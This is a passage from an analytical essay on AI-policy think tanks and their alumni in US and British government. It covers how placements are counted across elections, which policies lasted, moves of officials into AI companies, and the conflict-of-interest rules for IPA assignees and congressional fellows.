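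CSET also claims some influence from outside government. In its review of 2023, it wrote that its early semiconductor research "laid part of the groundwork" for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidised American chip factories, and linked to Khan's 2021 paper. The subsidy plan can't have come from that paper, which describes an earlier version, the CHIPS for America Act, as a bill introduced in Congress in 2020. The recommendations CSET gave Congress on the earlier bill, at legislators' request, are a more plausible source of influence.

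### When alumni are in office and the proposal fails

The export controls that people cite as CSET's great success also provide the best example of a failed proposal. Khan had advised against banning sales of advanced AI chips to civilian buyers and against acting before US allies did, but the government decided to do both while he was on the National Security Council.

Khan may have argued for his original plan and lost, or he may have changed his mind, as some of his colleagues apparently did, because AI was advancing faster than he had expected when he wrote the papers. If he changed his mind, CSET's published proposal failed while its former staff got what they wanted. An organisation that claims credit for the controls should say whether the credit is for its research or for the later judgement of its former staff, because in this case the two differed.

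GovAI may be another example. In 2025 its researchers proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI in Britain, while Leung was advising the prime minister. The institute's 2024 report had said that the country had no new AI legislation and that regulating too early could damage innovation, so the idea faced some resistance from the start. But such proposals can take years to succeed, and it's too early to call this one a failure.

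The influence of Horizon's fellows is harder to assess because Horizon says it takes no policy positions, so it has no proposals whose success could be tracked. The Washington Examiner found one fellow who had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who had studied export controls at the Bureau of Industry and Security. It also reported that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips.

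The Examiner asked Senator Banks's office whether the fellow had helped to write the bill, but the office didn't reply. The timing passes a hoop test, since the office had hosted the fellow before Banks introduced the bill, but the article contains nothing close to a smoking gun. Many Republicans wanted tougher limits on chip sales to China, and Banks could easily have wanted them without the fellow's influence. Someone close to Horizon also told the Examiner that Horizon's fellows disagree about export controls and that some are sceptical of them.

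Failures like these are hard to find because people rarely write about them. A journalist can write a long article about a rule that disrupted the global chip industry, but few editors would want one about an adviser who spent a year recommending a policy that the minister never seriously considered. The adviser's former think tank also has no reason to publicise the failure.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

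Of these cases, only the export controls offer good evidence that former think tank staff changed a decision. In the others, the alumni or their organisations had access, and some had considerable power, but no public evidence shows what would have happened without them. These cases therefore don't support a success rate of one in four or one in five.

The first difficulty is that the known cases are the ones journalists chose to report. Suppose 100 former think tank staff work in government and only five ever change an important decision. Journalists will write about those five, and a reader of their articles will find influence in every case, even though the true rate is 5%.

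A famous case reveals little about other alumni, and CSET's count is an example. CSET had counted 19 former staff and students in public service by the end of 2021. If Matheny, Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan were all among them and all had influence, the rate would be at least 21%. But Khan and Buchanan were on loan from Georgetown, so CSET may not have counted them as former staff. The four also worked on the same policy, so they are closer to one success than to four. Nobody outside CSET knows what the rest of the 19 did.

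A proper estimate would need a random sample of alumni in government. For each person, researchers would pick one decision that the person's office helped make, without knowing its outcome, and then apply the same tests. They would also have to trace some decisions in offices with no alumni, to see how often the government adopts a think tank's ideas without hiring anyone from it.

Tracing whether former think tank staff changed particular decisions would take a lot of work, and the answer would still be rough. If researchers traced 20 people and found that none had changed the decision, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. They would also miss some real influence, because much of the evidence is in private conversations. But even a rough estimate would help show whether Chhabra's experience is typical or rare among people who leave think tanks for government.

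## What happens to placements after elections and when officials join AI companies?

On 21 January 2021, the day after Joe Biden took office, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, congratulated nine of its experts and alumni on their new posts in his administration. It added that two of its board members, Kurt Campbell and Avril Haines, were also joining the administration (CNAS, 2021). Its chief executive, Richard Fontaine, said the group demonstrated CNAS's "track record of developing bold and innovative national security policies".

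Harvard's Belfer Center published a similar list that autumn, *Center Alumni Tapped to Serve the Nation* (2021). It names 14 people, but at least four of them had jobs with no obvious link to the election. Jeffrey Fields was an FBI agent, and Caitlin Conley was an army major on loan to the National Security Council. Aoibheann Thinnes had a one-year fellowship at the Pentagon. Raina Davis worked for the National Security Commission on AI, which dated from Trump's first term.

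### Can better research explain the timing?

The change of president on 20 January 2021 is a much simpler explanation than research quality for why so many of CNAS's people entered government at once. Before Biden took office, they had already written the reports that CNAS praised, but those reports hadn't got them jobs under Trump. Research quality could explain the timing only if it had improved sharply around the inauguration.

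Some of these people were also returning to government. David Cohen again became deputy director of the CIA, a job he had held under President Obama. Sasha Baker, who is on the Belfer list, had been deputy chief of staff to Obama's defense secretary Ash Carter. They would have had a good chance of a post under any Democratic president, with or without a think tank. A think tank gives such people a salary and a reason to keep up with their subject while the other party is in power.

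Research quality could still affect who gets picked. A new president has more than 4,000 posts to fill, according to Brookings' *Assessing President Trump's second-term staffing record* (2026), and a good report may help its author beat other candidates from the same party. A test of this should compare CNAS with other think tanks whose staff Biden might have hired, because comparing CNAS's placements in 2021 with those in 2019 would mostly measure the effect of the election.

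The same problem affects CSET's count of 19 former staff and students in public service, which dates from the end of Biden's first year. A count made 12 months earlier couldn't have included Matheny and Chhabra, however good CSET's work was by then.

A burst of placements also hurts the think tank by taking its senior staff. CNAS lost its executive vice president and three programme directors to the new administration in the same month.

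### Who staffed the second Trump administration?

In January 2025, the political appointees from CSET lost their White House jobs along with the rest of Biden's team. Chhabra joined the AI company Anthropic and Buchanan became an adviser to it, according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*. The number of alumni in career posts who stayed is unknown.

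The conservative groups America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the Heritage Foundation and the Center for Renewing America had spent years preparing to replace Biden's appointees. Brookings found that Trump gave key roles in planning to all three, and that his team valued loyalty above all else when choosing staff.

The published counts vary a lot:

| Group | Who counted | Number | Who is included |
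|---|---|---|---|
| AFPI | AFPI | More than 96 | Alumni who entered the executive branch from January 2025 to March 2026 |
| AFPI | A hostile outside group | 27 | Senior staff and board members, including nominees |
| Heritage Foundation | The same outside group | 8 | The same |
| Contributors to Project 2025 | The same outside group | 17 | People who worked on Heritage's 900-page plan for the new administration |

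The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) also said that six of its leaders had joined the Cabinet. The lower figures are from *Mapping the Authoritarian Movement*, by the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism. That group describes AFPI as far-right but had no obvious reason to play down AFPI's importance, and it says its own figures are probably too low because it left out junior staff. Leaving out junior staff and the earlier date probably explain most of the gap between 27 and 96.

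The counts of 27, 17 and 8 can't be added together because they overlap. John Ratcliffe, who became director of the CIA, had worked at AFPI and contributed to Project 2025, and James Sherk had worked at both AFPI and Heritage.

Many of AFPI's placements were also returns to government. Veterans of Trump's first administration set up AFPI after he lost the 2020 election, and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism counted at least 27 AFPI people who had served in that administration. *Trump-aligned think tank announces new roster for 2nd term* (Bravender, 2025) reported that AFPI was having to refill its top ranks by March 2025. CNAS had the same experience four years earlier with the Democrats.

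More placements don't necessarily mean more policy. Heritage had eight people in the outside count, yet it told donors in June 2026 that the administration had carried out 53% of Project 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026). AFPI claims that nearly 91% of its agenda has been "advanced or implemented", a looser standard because "advanced" could mean very little. Both organisations were promoting themselves, and neither figure shows what Trump would have done without them.

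### Who got the AI jobs?

Few of these people worked on AI. For that work, the administration relied heavily on technology investors, including David Sacks, who became its "AI and crypto czar". Common Dreams noted that Scott Kupor, the federal personnel director, had been a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Dean Ball was the best-known think tank placement in AI policy. He had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, according to MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Dean Ball as Senior AI, Emerging Tech Advisor*. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025. He announced his departure on 11 August, less than three weeks after Trump presented the AI Action Plan that Ball had helped write.

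Ball then went to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that began in Silicon Valley. MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI* says he was "rejoining" it, so both Mercatus and FAI could claim him as a placement.

Sources differ on how much of the plan Ball wrote. Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) says he "played a key role in drafting" it. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that opposes him, says he was its primary drafter. Even if he wrote most of it, his superiors decided what went in.

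The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) lists "talent pipelines" among its activities but doesn't publish a count of its placements. Its revenue rose from $5 million in 2024 to about $20 million in 2025, according to *FAI's 2025 Growth and Program Breakdown* (2026). FAI attributes this to the growing importance of technology policy. Having friends in the new administration probably helped too, in which case elections affect think tanks' budgets as well as their placements.

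By June 2026 the White House team was changing again. Sacks had moved to an advisory council, and Sriram Krishnan, another main AI adviser, was about to leave. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) named the officials taking over, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. The article doesn't mention a think tank background for any of them.

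A placement can end quickly. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, formerly on Anthropic's technical staff, became head of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, and lost the job within days. Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that officials told reporters nobody had informed them of his appointment. His replacement, Chris Fall, had worked in the Energy Department during Trump's first term and then at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation.

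Other kinds of placement survive a change of party better. Horizon's 2026 class was its largest so far, and CSET's Josh Goldstein was at a federal cybersecurity agency that July, well into Trump's second term. In Britain, Jade Leung joined the AI Safety Institute under a Conservative government, stayed after Labour won the 2024 election and later advised the new prime minister. Her case suggests that a technical post in a new institution can be more secure than a political one in the White House, at least when both parties want the institution.

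### How much of the earlier alumni's work lasted?

FAI says it judges itself by whether its ideas "endure across administrations and political cycles". The policies that people associate with CSET and RAND have mixed results on this demanding test.

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI on his first day back in office. It had been in force for less than 15 months. The revocation removed the basis for requiring companies to report on their most powerful models, the part of the order that RAND had reportedly pushed for. The Economic Policy Institute's *Biden Administration Actions on AI* says the new administration has also undone much of Biden's work on how AI affects employees.

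The government kept testing AI models, though. It dropped the word "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, which continued as CAISI. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test some models before release, according to Goldman. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which companies would release models only "after they've been proven safe". In June, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic that amounted to a licensing system, Axios reported.

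Goldman attributes the change of mind mainly to Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to find and exploit security flaws alarmed officials. A government with no testing institute might have reacted to Mythos by creating one. Biden's advisers probably helped by leaving behind a team that already knew how to run the tests, so the administration could act sooner. The tests depend heavily on companies' cooperation, whereas Biden's reporting rule was compulsory.

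There were two chip rules, and their fates are easy to confuse. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued one that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing this rule, two days before companies would have had to comply.

The withdrawal didn't repeal the separate October 2022 controls on China. The Biden administration had tightened those controls in 2023 and 2024, and the Trump administration kept the basic system but relaxed part of it. In January 2026, the Commerce Department ended the presumption of denial for selling Nvidia's H200 and similarly powerful chips to China, and said it would consider applications case by case. The H200 is more capable than the A100 and H100 chips that the 2022 rule had kept out of China.

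Commerce didn't relax the controls on chipmaking equipment in the same way, so the part of the 2022 rule that followed Khan's research most closely had lasted better than the chip ban, which he had advised against. Perhaps the equipment controls lasted because the research behind them was sound, but Nvidia has also had far more reason than equipment makers to fight the chip ban. The Wire China's *Kei Koizumi on the U.S.-China AI Competition*, an interview with a former Biden science official, discusses Nvidia's influence in the White House.

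Whether a policy lasts is a separate question from who caused it. If alumni brought about the 2023 order, they had real influence for 15 months, even though little of the order is left. The equipment controls have survived, but that isn't evidence of CSET alumni's influence if the controls would have happened without CSET.

### Moves from government to AI companies

In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project, the watchdog that criticised Ball, began publishing a list of senior Biden officials who had gone to work in the AI industry. The first version, in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), named 98 people. A week later the total was over 100. OpenAI had hired 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three, according to the group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026).

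The list covers people who held a senior post in the executive branch under Biden and now work for an AI company or sit on its board. The project judges seniority by title and scope of work, and it includes civil servants as well as political appointees. It also counts chip makers, lobbying groups, venture capital firms and consultancies with AI clients as AI companies. The four companies above account for 48 people, fewer than half of those on the list.

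The Revolving Door Project also widened the category slightly during the first week. Its 3 August version included venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups, and by 10 August it had added other investment firms. Some of the increase from 98 to over 100 may come from that change.

The project is openly hostile to these moves. It compiled the list because it doesn't want a future Democratic administration to hire these people for senior jobs, and it says hiring them would be "a major fumble". It concedes that Trump's cuts may have forced out some officials who had wanted to stay, but says they could have found work outside AI. The project's hostility doesn't make the list wrong, and it invites corrections. But the researchers searched for former officials who had joined AI companies, so the list can't show how common such moves are. If all 100 people on it had been political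 appointees, they would equal about 2.5% of the posts a president fills.

The list also leaves out Republicans. Anthropic has put Chris Liddell, an official from Trump's first term, on its board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*). Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new policy team (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*). So the figure of 22 doesn't show that OpenAI prefers Democrats.

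Hiring former officials can even make a company's relations with the government worse. Goldman suggests that Anthropic's hiring of Biden officials, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, may have contributed to its bad relations with Trump's advisers. Companies hire from government for other reasons too. By November 2026 OpenAI had reportedly recruited from the CIA, and Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, connects such hiring with the threat from foreign spies. An expert who protects a company's secrets and one who lobbies Congress would each add one to a count like this. (Whether the hope of such a job affects officials' decisions while they are in government is a separate question.)

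### How many of them came from AI policy organisations?

The tracker's rules cover government posts and current employers, not earlier think tank jobs, so it has no total for CSET, GovAI, RAND or IAPS alumni. The newsletter about the tracker describes 13 of the officials at the four companies, and one of them, Chhabra, is certainly a CSET alumnus. This is not a reliable estimate of the share across the whole list, because the newsletter picked people whose government work was useful to their new employers.

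It would be easy to overcount CSET alumni. Joel Meyer, who runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies, is on the list and on CSET's advisory board, but he is an outside adviser, not a former staff member. Buchanan is a CSET alumnus, but he is harder to classify because he was an adviser to Anthropic, while the tracker's rule mentions employees and board members.

Some moves fall outside the rules. Tina Huang went from CSET to a congressional office and later worked on responsible AI at Google, according to CSIS's *Tina Huang*. The tracker wouldn't include her because Congress isn't part of the executive branch. The August list couldn't include Paul Christiano, a former US AI safety official, as an OpenAI recruit because he didn't join the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation until September 2026, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as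 Director* (2026).

Comparing the names on the tracker with each organisation's old staff pages would show the actual overlap. Checking 100 people would take a few days, and it would also be worth checking those who went into industry from career posts.

### The same person in different counts

Sasha Baker was on Belfer's list of alumni in government in 2021. In 2026 she was on the Revolving Door Project's list of officials who had joined the AI industry, because she now works on national security policy at OpenAI. Each list correctly showed where she worked at the time.

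Four of the people in this account show what happens when someone counts at different times:

| Person | December 2021 | June 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Government | RAND | RAND |
| Tarun Chhabra | Government | Outside government | Anthropic |
| Sasha Baker | Government | Outside government | OpenAI |
| Dean Ball | Outside government | Government | OpenAI |
| **In government on that date** | **3** | **1** | **0** |
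| **In government at any time since 2021** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

By August 2026 none of the four worked in government and three worked for AI companies, but the cumulative total was still four.

Some former officials will also return to government. In July 2026, former Obama and Biden officials launched the American Innovation Policy Forum to shape Democratic policy on AI before the 2028 election, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Its fellows were due to start briefing members of Congress that autumn. If a Democrat wins, the forum may be able to publish a list like CNAS's in January 2029, and some of the people on it will already have been on another organization's list in 2021.

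Person-years account for how long people serve, which neither kind of headcount does. They are useful for judging a talent pipeline but nearly useless for judging influence. Matheny was at the White House from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner, and Ball was there for about four months. Together they served for roughly a year and seven months, less than one Horizon fellow on a two-year placement, but that is no reason to think the fellow had more influence than they did.

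Counting person-years shows the effect of an election. Suppose an organisation had 20 alumni in government at the end of 2024, and 12 of them were political appointees who left on 20 January 2025. If the other eight stayed all year and nobody new joined, its alumni would have worked just under nine person-years in government in 2025, compared with 20 in 2024 if all of them had worked that full year. The cumulative number of placements would still be 20.

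AFPI's figure of 96 has the same weakness, since it counts people who entered the executive branch and doesn't subtract those who have left. Brookings found that just under 30% of the most senior White House jobs changed hands in 2025. Some of the people who left those jobs moved to other government posts, so fewer left government altogether, but some of AFPI's alumni have presumably left too.

A dated snapshot would fix this only if the organisation used the same date every year. The hypothetical organisation's annual report, published in spring 2025, could truthfully say that 20 alumni were in government on 31 December 2024, although only eight were still there by the time it came out.

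## When does a placement create a conflict of interest?

The dates of an official's employment matter for conflicts of interest as well as for counting placements. US law treats a current employer, one the official left six months ago, and one the official left two years ago differently. Its rules depend very little on who funded those employers, although most of the argument about AI placements concerns that funding.

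An official has a conflict of interest when a private interest or tie could affect how they carry out their duties, or could reasonably appear to. An official can have a conflict and still decide every question fairly. Since nobody else can check officials' motives, the rules mostly require them to stay out of certain decisions.

### The rules for officials

The strictest rule is a criminal law, Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which bars executive branch officials from taking a substantial personal part in a matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The interests of a spouse, minor child or business partner count as the official's own. So do those of any organisation where the official is currently a director, trustee or employee, and those of anyone with whom the official is negotiating a job.

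Suppose a Georgetown researcher goes to an agency on an IPA assignment. She still works for Georgetown, so she can't help decide whether the agency gives Georgetown a grant, even if she would gain nothing herself. If she starts talking to OpenAI about a job, she also has to keep out of matters that affect OpenAI's finances, though only hoping for a job there doesn't require this.

The ban applies to "particular matters", such as contracts and investigations. Under the ethics regulations, it also applies to rules aimed at a single industry, but not to broad policy debates. The effect on someone's finances has to be direct and predictable. The official responsible for the appointment can waive the ban in writing if the interest is too small to be likely to matter, and the public can ask for a copy.

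Section 209 bars executive branch officials from taking a salary, or a top-up to one, from anyone but the government for doing their government job, and whoever pays them commits an offence too. If CSET topped up the salary of a former analyst who now worked at the Pentagon, both would be breaking the law. OpenJurist's *18 U.S.C. § 209* lists exceptions, including for money from state and local governments, for people who serve without government pay, and for "special" government employees, who work for the government for only part of the year. Without that last exception, few people with ordinary jobs could sit on an advisory committee.

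The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows more outside funding. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, someone on loan to an agency counts as its employee under sections 208 and 209, but the agency can arrange the loan "with or without reimbursement" of the home employer. A think tank can therefore legally pay the whole salary of a person who works full-time for the government. The two employers can also agree on who supervises the work, so the term "IPA assignment" alone doesn't establish who does.

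A milder, non-criminal rule covers recent employers. CDC's *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, an ethics guide, explains that officials have a "covered relationship" with anyone they worked for in the past year. If a reasonable person would question an official's impartiality in a matter involving such an employer, the official should stay out of it unless the agency authorises them to take part. An older guide from the Office of Government Ethics, also called *Impartiality in Performing Official Duties*, adds that the rule applies to matters with specific parties, such as a contract or a grant, not to general rulemaking.

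An analyst who left CSET six months ago would normally stay out of her agency's contracts with CSET, but she could write an export rule that CSET had recommended. A full year after leaving, she could handle the contracts too. Supervisors can be stricter and withhold work from someone because of appearances that the rule doesn't cover, according to a note in the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces as it stood in February 2026.

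Britain relies more on codes of conduct and contracts. Secondees to a government department, such as the GovAI staff on loan to the science and technology department, normally have to follow the Civil Service Code, which forbids officials to use their position to further their own or anyone else's private interests. They declare their outside interests, and the department decides which work to keep away from them. A breach is a disciplinary matter and not in itself a crime.

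### The rules for fellows in Congress

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* said that the IPA lets non-profits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill, and the Washington Examiner later repeated the claim. The text of the Act doesn't support it. Non-profits can lend people only to a "Federal agency", which the U.S. Code defines to include executive agencies, the courts, the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, among others, but neither the House nor the Senate. The federal personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office has little in common with a listed agency such as the Library of Congress.

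The Act can cover Horizon fellows in executive agencies if Horizon qualifies as a non-profit that offers advice, research or education to governments, which it probably does.

The mistake matters because sections 208 and 209 and the impartiality rule apply only to the executive branch. Fellows in Congress follow House and Senate rules instead. These are stricter in one respect than the rules for executive branch officials, because they limit the subjects a fellow can work on.

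The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual 2022 Edition* tells offices not to give fellows duties that would directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, or anyone else the fellow is affiliated with, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. In one example, a drug company's scientist may spend a year with the Science Committee while the company pays her, if she doesn't work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The manual acknowledges that the House technically can't enforce its rules against people it doesn't employ.

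It also defines a fellow as someone on a mid-career programme who still gets their usual pay from a sponsoring employer. The scientist fits that definition better than a Horizon fellow does, because Horizon usually starts paying people only when they join the fellowship. The Senate's definition is wider and expressly includes people whose fellowship comes from a foundation (Senate Ethics Committee, 2021).

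Senate fellows may not work on issues that touch the interests of the company or industry that funds them, according to the Senate's ethics manual, which the Project On Government Oversight quotes in *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*. Offices must also avoid the appearance of a conflict. The *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires a supervisor to report who pays the fellow and how much, at the start of the fellowship and every quarter. The House requires no such reports. Senate fellows who work full-time for more than 90 days in a year agree in writing to follow the Senate's code of conduct.

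Few fellows have to disclose their own investments. The Senate's salary threshold for disclosure was $132,552 in 2021, and Horizon paid most of its fellows $105,000 in 2023. An ordinary Horizon fellow could therefore have owned shares in an AI company without having to report them publicly.

Many offices have also ignored the forms that do apply. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* compared Senate records with a directory of fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The records contained both required forms for only 30% of the 230 Senate placements between 2008 and 2018, and for half of the 26 placements in 2018. Horizon's fellows came later and may have a better filing record.

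Even a complete form names only the sponsor. POGO cites an institute for Asian American political representation that sent four fellows to Congress in 2017 and 2018. Their forms correctly named the institute as their sponsor, but the fellows did not have to mention that Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute were among the backers of its fellowship programme.

### Horizon's fellows in the Senate

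In October 2023, Politico reported that the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Photographs showed at least two Horizon fellows at a closed Senate meeting with the heads of technology companies.

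Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies made this contentious. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Open Philanthropy replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic.

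Tim Stretton of POGO thought fellows should keep away from their funder's policy interests. He went further, saying they shouldn't draft bills or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might conceivably gain. People disagreed about who would gain from licensing. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that it would entrench the leading companies, while Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued that it would burden those companies most and so help smaller rivals. The direction hardly matters for a conflict of interest, because licensing would affect OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances either way.

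The Senate's rule is difficult to apply to Horizon because it concerns the interests of the company or industry that provides the funding, and neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy is a company in the AI industry. Horizon also takes no policy positions. Read narrowly, the rule lets Horizon's fellows work on any subject, while a company's fellow has to avoid whatever affects the company. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to this kind of arrangement. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff in Congress through a supposedly independent foundation. He wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from.

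POGO sponsors congressional fellows, so it doesn't object to outside pay as such. It publishes their stipends, and they agree not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. That promise is narrower than the standard Stretton applied to Horizon. POGO campaigns for stronger oversight of the government, so if its fellows had to avoid every subject in which it had a policy interest, a congressional committee might have little work to give them.

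Horizon's main defence, as it told the Washington Examiner, is that what fellows do is "entirely driven by their host organization". It had earlier told Politico that it doesn't steer fellows to particular offices. This is a good answer to the charge that a donor gives fellows instructions, but it is weaker against Stretton's objection, which would apply even if the senator chose every task.

Horizon was also less separate from its funder at the start. In its call for applicants to the 2022 class, Open Philanthropy said that it would pay some fellows directly and that an extension would need the agreement of the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy. It listed drafting legislation among the likely tasks of a fellow in Congress. Levine said that Open Philanthropy had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, because Horizon's founders did this as consultants. Even if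 that is right, Open Philanthropy had some say over who stayed, because fellows needed its consent for a second year.

Horizon has since become the employer and found other donors, but Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, still gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner. That was more than four times what Horizon had spent in its first year as an independent non-profit, and enough to pay the salaries of a class of 35 for about three years. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has given millions more. It passes on money for wealthy clients, so readers of a donor list can't tell whose money it was.

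By late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so it is hard to argue that it serves one party. But under the fundraising policy that Zwetsloot described to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon screens donors for what they want from the government without screening their financial holdings. A donor with a large stake in an AI company could pass by having no policy goals or by not disclosing them.

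### Matheny, Buchanan and the White House

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The documents show that Matheny used the IPA to bring Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House, where Buchanan helped develop AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

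The article connects this arrangement to Anthropic through CSET's main donor, Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time the two men joined the administration. Buchanan then helped design the chip export controls. In 2025 Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration, urging it to keep the controls.

Anthropic's letter is weak evidence about decisions made three years earlier, when the company was new and had much less at stake. Companies often support policies that suit them but that they had no part in creating. The Examiner itself cautions that ties to CSET don't mean the think tank or its donors dictated the two men's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

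Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Congress had passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government, and that both Biden and Trump had used it to hire AI experts.

Nothing in the published account contradicts Buchanan. As a Georgetown employee on loan, he would have had to stay out of decisions that affected Georgetown's finances. But section 208 doesn't cover the investments of a donor to an official's employer, so Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic didn't legally bar him from working on AI policy. The impartiality rule wouldn't normally have applied either, because the export controls were a general rule. Buchanan advised Anthropic after he left government. Section 208 would have applied if he had been negotiating with the company while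 still in office, but the Examiner doesn't report that he was.

The impartiality rule may have been more relevant to the hiring than to the chips. Matheny had led CSET until shortly before he joined the White House in March 2021. Georgetown's agreement to lend Buchanan in return for monthly payments looks like a matter with a specific party. If Matheny took part in it within a year of leaving CSET, he may have needed authorisation, which his agency could have given because it wanted Buchanan's expertise. The article doesn't report whether anyone authorised his participation or whether another official approved the agreement.

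In 2023 Moskovitz promised to put any return on his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. In 2025 he transferred the shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Politico had put his fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023, so the stake would have been less than 3% of it. That makes it fairly implausible that he funded think tanks to protect the investment, though $500 million is a lot of money by the standards of AI policy.

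The transfer means Moskovitz can't get richer from those shares, but it doesn't remove the financial interest. If the charity keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic does well, and organisations that depend on his giving could benefit. The transfer also came too late to affect Buchanan's case, as Buchanan had been at the White House since 2021 and left when Biden did.

### Senator Cruz's letters

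Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, had raised the same worry about IPA assignments two years before the documents came out. He wrote to the Commerce Secretary on 1 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He sent similar letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*.

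Biden's executive order on AI told agencies to take more than 100 actions. The White House said in April 2024 that they had finished everything due within 180 days, but they had hired only 150 people for AI roles. Cruz suggested that staff on IPA assignments might have done the rest of the work. He cited press reports that Moskovitz was paying fellows at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department, and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was funding his associates' posts in the White House science office. Cruz wrote that large AI companies were "in effect" shaping policy "from the inside".

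That conclusion goes well beyond his evidence. Moskovitz and Schmidt are rich men with interests in technology, but the letter doesn't show that an AI company chose or paid any official. It names two officials who had worked for AI companies, Paul Christiano at OpenAI and Tantum Collins at Google DeepMind, but doesn't claim that either was on an IPA assignment or was still being paid by the old employer. Agencies could also have met the deadlines by giving existing staff more work, a possibility Cruz listed.

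Cruz had a much better point about secrecy. Agencies don't have to report IPA assignments to the federal personnel office, so nobody has a full list. Cruz asked the Commerce Department to name everyone working there under the programme, describe their work on AI and hand over the written agreements. If the White House had routinely published such agreements, anyone could have read the terms of Buchanan's in 2021. Instead, the terms became public five years later because a newspaper asked for them. They also show that Buchanan's expertise wasn't free, although Cruz had assumed that the expertise of IPA staff usually was.

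In September 2024 Cruz asked Matheny to explain RAND's part in drafting the executive order and to identify everyone at RAND who had worked with or for the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024). That November he wrote to the Justice Department about GovAI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* accuses GovAI, a British organisation, of lobbying in Washington without registering as a foreign agent. The foreign agents law concerns who lobbies, so an official who used to work at GovAI could have a conflict of interest whether or not GovAI had registered.

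### How the two cases compare

| | Horizon fellow in a Senate office | Buchanan at the White House |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the salary | Horizon | Georgetown |
| Who finally bore the cost | Horizon's donors | The US government |
| Who supervised | The senator's staff | Senior White House staff, according to Buchanan |
| Links to Anthropic | Horizon, Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz | Georgetown, Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz |
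| Main rules | The Senate's rules on fellows | Sections 208 and 209, the impartiality rule and the IPA |

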